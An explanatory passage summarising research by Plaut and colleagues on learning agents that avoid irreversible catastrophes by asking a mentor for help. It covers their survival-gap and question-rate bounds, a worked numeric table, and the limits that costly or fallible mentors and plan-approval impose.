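A more practical approach is to ask for help in unfamiliar situations. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that never observes how close it came to disaster and learns only from what a mentor does when asked. They measure the agent's failure as the mentor's probability of surviving all T steps minus the agent's.

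Plaut and colleagues' main assumption is that advice carries over to similar situations. If the agent does in situation x what the mentor would do in situation x′, its chance of survival on that step changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′. They prove that this assumption isn't enough by itself, because in the worst case an agent that asks for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would.

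The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary conditions, where mistakes aren't fatal. The agent gives more weight to policies in the class that have matched the mentor's past answers, and usually follows one of them. It also asks at random from time to time, and whenever the proposed action has no precedent in a similar enough situation. If n numbers describe each situation, then, apart from constants and logarithms,

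survival gap ≤ T^(−1/(2n+1))

number of questions ≤ T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

The constants depend on L, on the complexity of the class, and on how widely the situations vary. With all of them set to 1, a million steps give:

| Numbers describing a situation | Survival gap at most | Share of steps with a question at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 6% | 25% |
| 10 | 52% | 72% |

Both figures eventually approach zero, but with ten numbers, halving the survival gap takes about two million times as many steps. These are upper limits, so a real agent might do much better.

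An agent must also achieve something. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows why this is hard with an example of two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help, an agent can't be sure of choosing correctly. The paper proves that, with a mentor and similar assumptions, an agent's average reward can approach the mentor's while the agent asks for help less and less often, even if some mistakes are permanent and nobody ever resets the agent.

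### When help is expensive or wrong

The agent's best questions are about facts that stay true over many trips. On the uncertain floor, a truthful answer lets the agent take the short route nine times out of ten, which saves 1.8 moves per trip on average. That is hardly worth interrupting someone for a single trip, but if the floor stays the same for a hundred trips, one answer saves about 180 moves.

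Asking about single actions is harder to justify. If a robot made one decision per second and deferred as often as Mentee did in its grid, someone would have to answer about every 15 seconds. The theorems show that the rate will fall, but a robot may wear out long before the rate is low enough.

The mentor can also be wrong, though an imperfect answer may still be useful. If a person called one slippery floor in ten dry, the agent would miss 10% of hazards, about as many as it misses after ten test moves without a slip. But an agent that only matches its mentor is no safer than the mentor. If the mentor avoids catastrophe on 99.9% of steps, an agent that copies it perfectly has a 63% chance of catastrophe over a thousand steps. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one, it may be better not to use the agent.

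It is safer for the agent to ask a person what they would do than to ask them to approve its plan. Cohen and colleagues point out that people may fail to recognise a complicated sequence of actions as dangerous, even though they would never carry it out themselves. For example, a person who always takes the long route might approve the agent's plan to take the short one.
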